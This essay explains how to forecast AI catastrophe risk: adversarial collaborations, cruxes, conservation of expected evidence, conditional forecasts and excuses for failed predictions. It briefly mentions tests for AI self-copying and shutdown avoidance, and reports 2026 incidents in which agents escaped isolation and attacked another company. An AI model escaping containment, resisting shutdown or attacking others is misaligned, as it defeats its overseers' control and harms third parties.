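Both the superforecasters and the experts predicted that the years to 2030 would be quiet, so a quiet period will be little evidence that the superforecasters were right and the experts wrong. Even if the event still hasn't occurred by 2100, someone who initially thought the two groups equally credible should raise their confidence in the superforecasters only from 50% to 53%.

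Asking more questions helps only if the answers are independent. The answers to seventy-three questions about different AI disasters might all depend on whether developers learn to control their systems, and would then provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent answers. Participants' estimates were also highly correlated across subjects, so people who feared AI tended to fear pathogens and nuclear war as well. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect different general views of how fragile the world is, which no single set of questions will test.

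### Signs agreed in advance

People who disagree about what will happen by 2100 could agree on earlier events that would change their minds. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people to look for such events, in what it calls an adversarial collaboration. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were experts concerned about AI. For eight weeks they read, debated and proposed "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates the most. Most of the cruxes would have an answer by 2030.

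Participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments contributed little to that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had started to pay to AI risk.

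One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer could be expected to narrow a typical disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

Probability theory explains why the figure is so low. A person's possible future estimates, weighted by their probability, must average to her present one, a rule called conservation of expected evidence. If two people agree on how likely a sign is, the expected gap between their estimates cannot shrink. Suppose both give a sign a 20% chance of appearing. The worried person's estimate, now 20%, would rise to 40% if the sign appeared and fall to 15% if it did not. The sceptic's, now 1%, would rise to 3% or fall to 0.5%. The gap would be 37 points if the sign appeared and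 14.5 if it did not, for a weighted average of 19 points, the same as today.

A sign can be expected to narrow a disagreement only if the two sides disagree about whether it will appear. The institute found that the sceptics' and the concerned group's expectations up to 2030 explained little of their disagreement about 2100. Demonstrations of harmful behaviour and new lethal technologies would change the sceptics' views most, while the concerned group cared more about progress in making AI systems follow human intentions.

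The exercise was still useful because participants had to say what evidence would count against their views, which Earl Warren never did about sabotage in California. The concerned group accepted that they should worry less if METR's tests found no such abilities by 2030, since years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing.

Most of the questions resolve in 2030, so the main comparison could not yet be made in late 2026. The 2026 incidents are relevant to the question about METR, which found that OpenAI's agents had escaped their isolation and attacked another company. Escaping a test is close to the abilities the question describes, but it does not show that a system could copy itself and avoid shutdown.

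The collaboration also found that the sceptics considered the danger plausible. Both groups expected AI to exceed human performance in nearly all economically important fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life very bad within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the median date at which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group. Most of their dispute was therefore about the hazard rate in this century.

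The sceptics' resistance is weaker evidence against the arguments than it may seem. The organisers chose the sceptics because they disagreed strongly with the concerned group. One participant pointed out that failing to persuade such people is different from failing to persuade superforecasters picked at random.

### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming another has happened. It can show which step in a mechanism people disagree about. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Hadshar reports that, under this assumption, the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without it. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

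On these figures, experts were at first about nine times as worried as superforecasters, and still six times as worried when both groups assumed the technology would arrive. This suggests that most of their disagreement is about what advanced AI would do rather than when it will exist.

The wording of the follow-up question makes this less certain. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, but the follow-up asked about human extinction without naming a cause. In the main tournament, the medians for extinction from any cause were also 1% and 6%. Some participants may have answered that broader question, in which case their estimates for AI might hardly have changed.

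Conditional forecasts can also expose inconsistency. If a person puts the risk at 1% given such AI by 2070, and at 0.225% overall, her answers are consistent only if she gives the technology at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by then. If she thinks it has a 50% chance, her overall estimate must be at least 0.5%. This check works for one person's answers but not for group medians, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

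Nobody can score these conditional forecasts unless the condition is met. If the technology has not arrived by 2070, the experts' 6% and the superforecasters' 1% will both remain untested. Conditions that will probably be met soon are therefore the most useful.

### Defending a failed forecast

Before running the tournaments that first identified superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting predictions from political experts. He went back to them after events such as the Soviet Union's collapse had proved many of them wrong. Few said they had been mistaken about how the world works. Some said that only the timing was off, or that the predicted event had almost happened. Others said that the conditions their forecast depended on had not been met, that an unforeseeable shock had intervened, or that the opposite error would have been worse.

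Any of these may be true. Part of Tetlock's evidence that people misuse them is that experts who had been right were much less inclined than experts who had been wrong to say that events had nearly gone the other way. He also asked some experts beforehand how likely an outcome would be if their own view was correct, and how likely it would be if a rival's view was correct. When the outcome favoured the rival, they changed their minds much less than their own estimates required.

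A forecaster can legitimately argue that an event almost happened when a near miss is more likely under her theory than under her rival's. Suppose she gave a referendum on independence an 80% chance of passing, a 15% chance of failing narrowly and a 5% chance of failing clearly, while her rival said 20%, 20% and 60%. A narrow failure favours the rival by 20 to 15, or about 1.3 to 1, and a clear failure favours him by 12 to 1. If the vote fails narrowly, she loses very little credibility, but she still loses some and cannot count the result as a success.

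Someone who says that only the timing was off should be able to point to the range of dates she originally gave. Suppose she gave an event a 40% chance of happening by 2020 and a 70% chance by 2030. If it has not happened by 2021, she can fairly say that this is consistent with her forecast. But her own figures now imply a 50% chance by 2030, so she needs a new reason if she still says 70%. If she had been 95% sure it would happen by 2020, her claim that only the timing was off would be much weaker.

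Unmet conditions excuse a failed forecast only if the forecaster defined them in advance, as the bioterrorism commission's call for decisive action showed. Forecasters who say they made the right mistake can justify a precaution, because it may be sensible to prepare for an unlikely event, but this defense doesn't justify having called the event probable.

Sceptics of AI progress can use these defences too. A superforecaster who gave the olympiad gold a 2.3% chance may say that improbable things sometimes happen. That would be a good answer if her other forecasts about AI had turned out well, but it is less convincing after four surprises in the same direction.

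*Long range subjective probability* proposes "Bayesian reputational bets" to make such excuses harder. Rival schools would agree beforehand how far an outcome should change each side's view. Their theories would then face the same test, and neither side could later dismiss the result as irrelevant.

### Expecting to worry more later

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about AI risk, noticed that many people became more worried each time a company released an impressive new model. This is reasonable if the model surprises them. But if they expected it, he argues, they should have been more worried beforehand.

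Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the next generation of AI will be far more capable. She expects to put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 5% if it is not. Her estimate today should be 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5%, or 17%. If she says 5% because the danger does not feel real yet, her estimate is inconsistent with the ones she expects to make later.

Carlsmith made this mistake himself. According to the figures Hadshar lists, he had given a 65% chance that people would be able to build the relevant kind of AI by 2070, and a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by then. Together these figures imply a risk of about 8% if such systems become possible. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he realised he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

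The same reasoning limits how likely a forecaster can think it is that her estimate will rise sharply. She can give at most a 1 in N chance that it will ever be N times higher. A sceptic at 0.12% cannot consistently think there is more than a 12% chance that she will ever reach 1%. If she thought the chance was 30%, those cases alone would add 0.3% to the average of her possible future estimates, putting it above her present one. Similarly, somebody almost certain of disaster should think it very unlikely that she will ever become much more hopeful.

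A small predictable rise in a risk estimate can still be reasonable. A patient who has a 90% chance of undergoing an operation, and a 2% chance of dying if he does, has a 1.8% risk of dying from it. That risk will probably rise to 2% when the hospital confirms the date. Likewise, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but only slightly dangerous should expect her estimate of the danger to rise a little as it approaches, not from 1% to 20%, and then to fall if it proves safe.

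Carlsmith's argument also assumes that the later opinion will be the better one, which he accepts is a matter of judgement. A person with a fear of flying may know that she will overestimate the chance of a crash once she is on board, but this gives her no reason to raise her estimate at home. To judge whether her future alarm about AI would be evidence or only anxiety, a forecaster can write down now which abilities she expects to see, by when, and how much each should change her estimate. If a new model then does only what she predicted and she is still far more worried than she planned to be, she has to decide whether her earlier plan or her current worry is mistaken.
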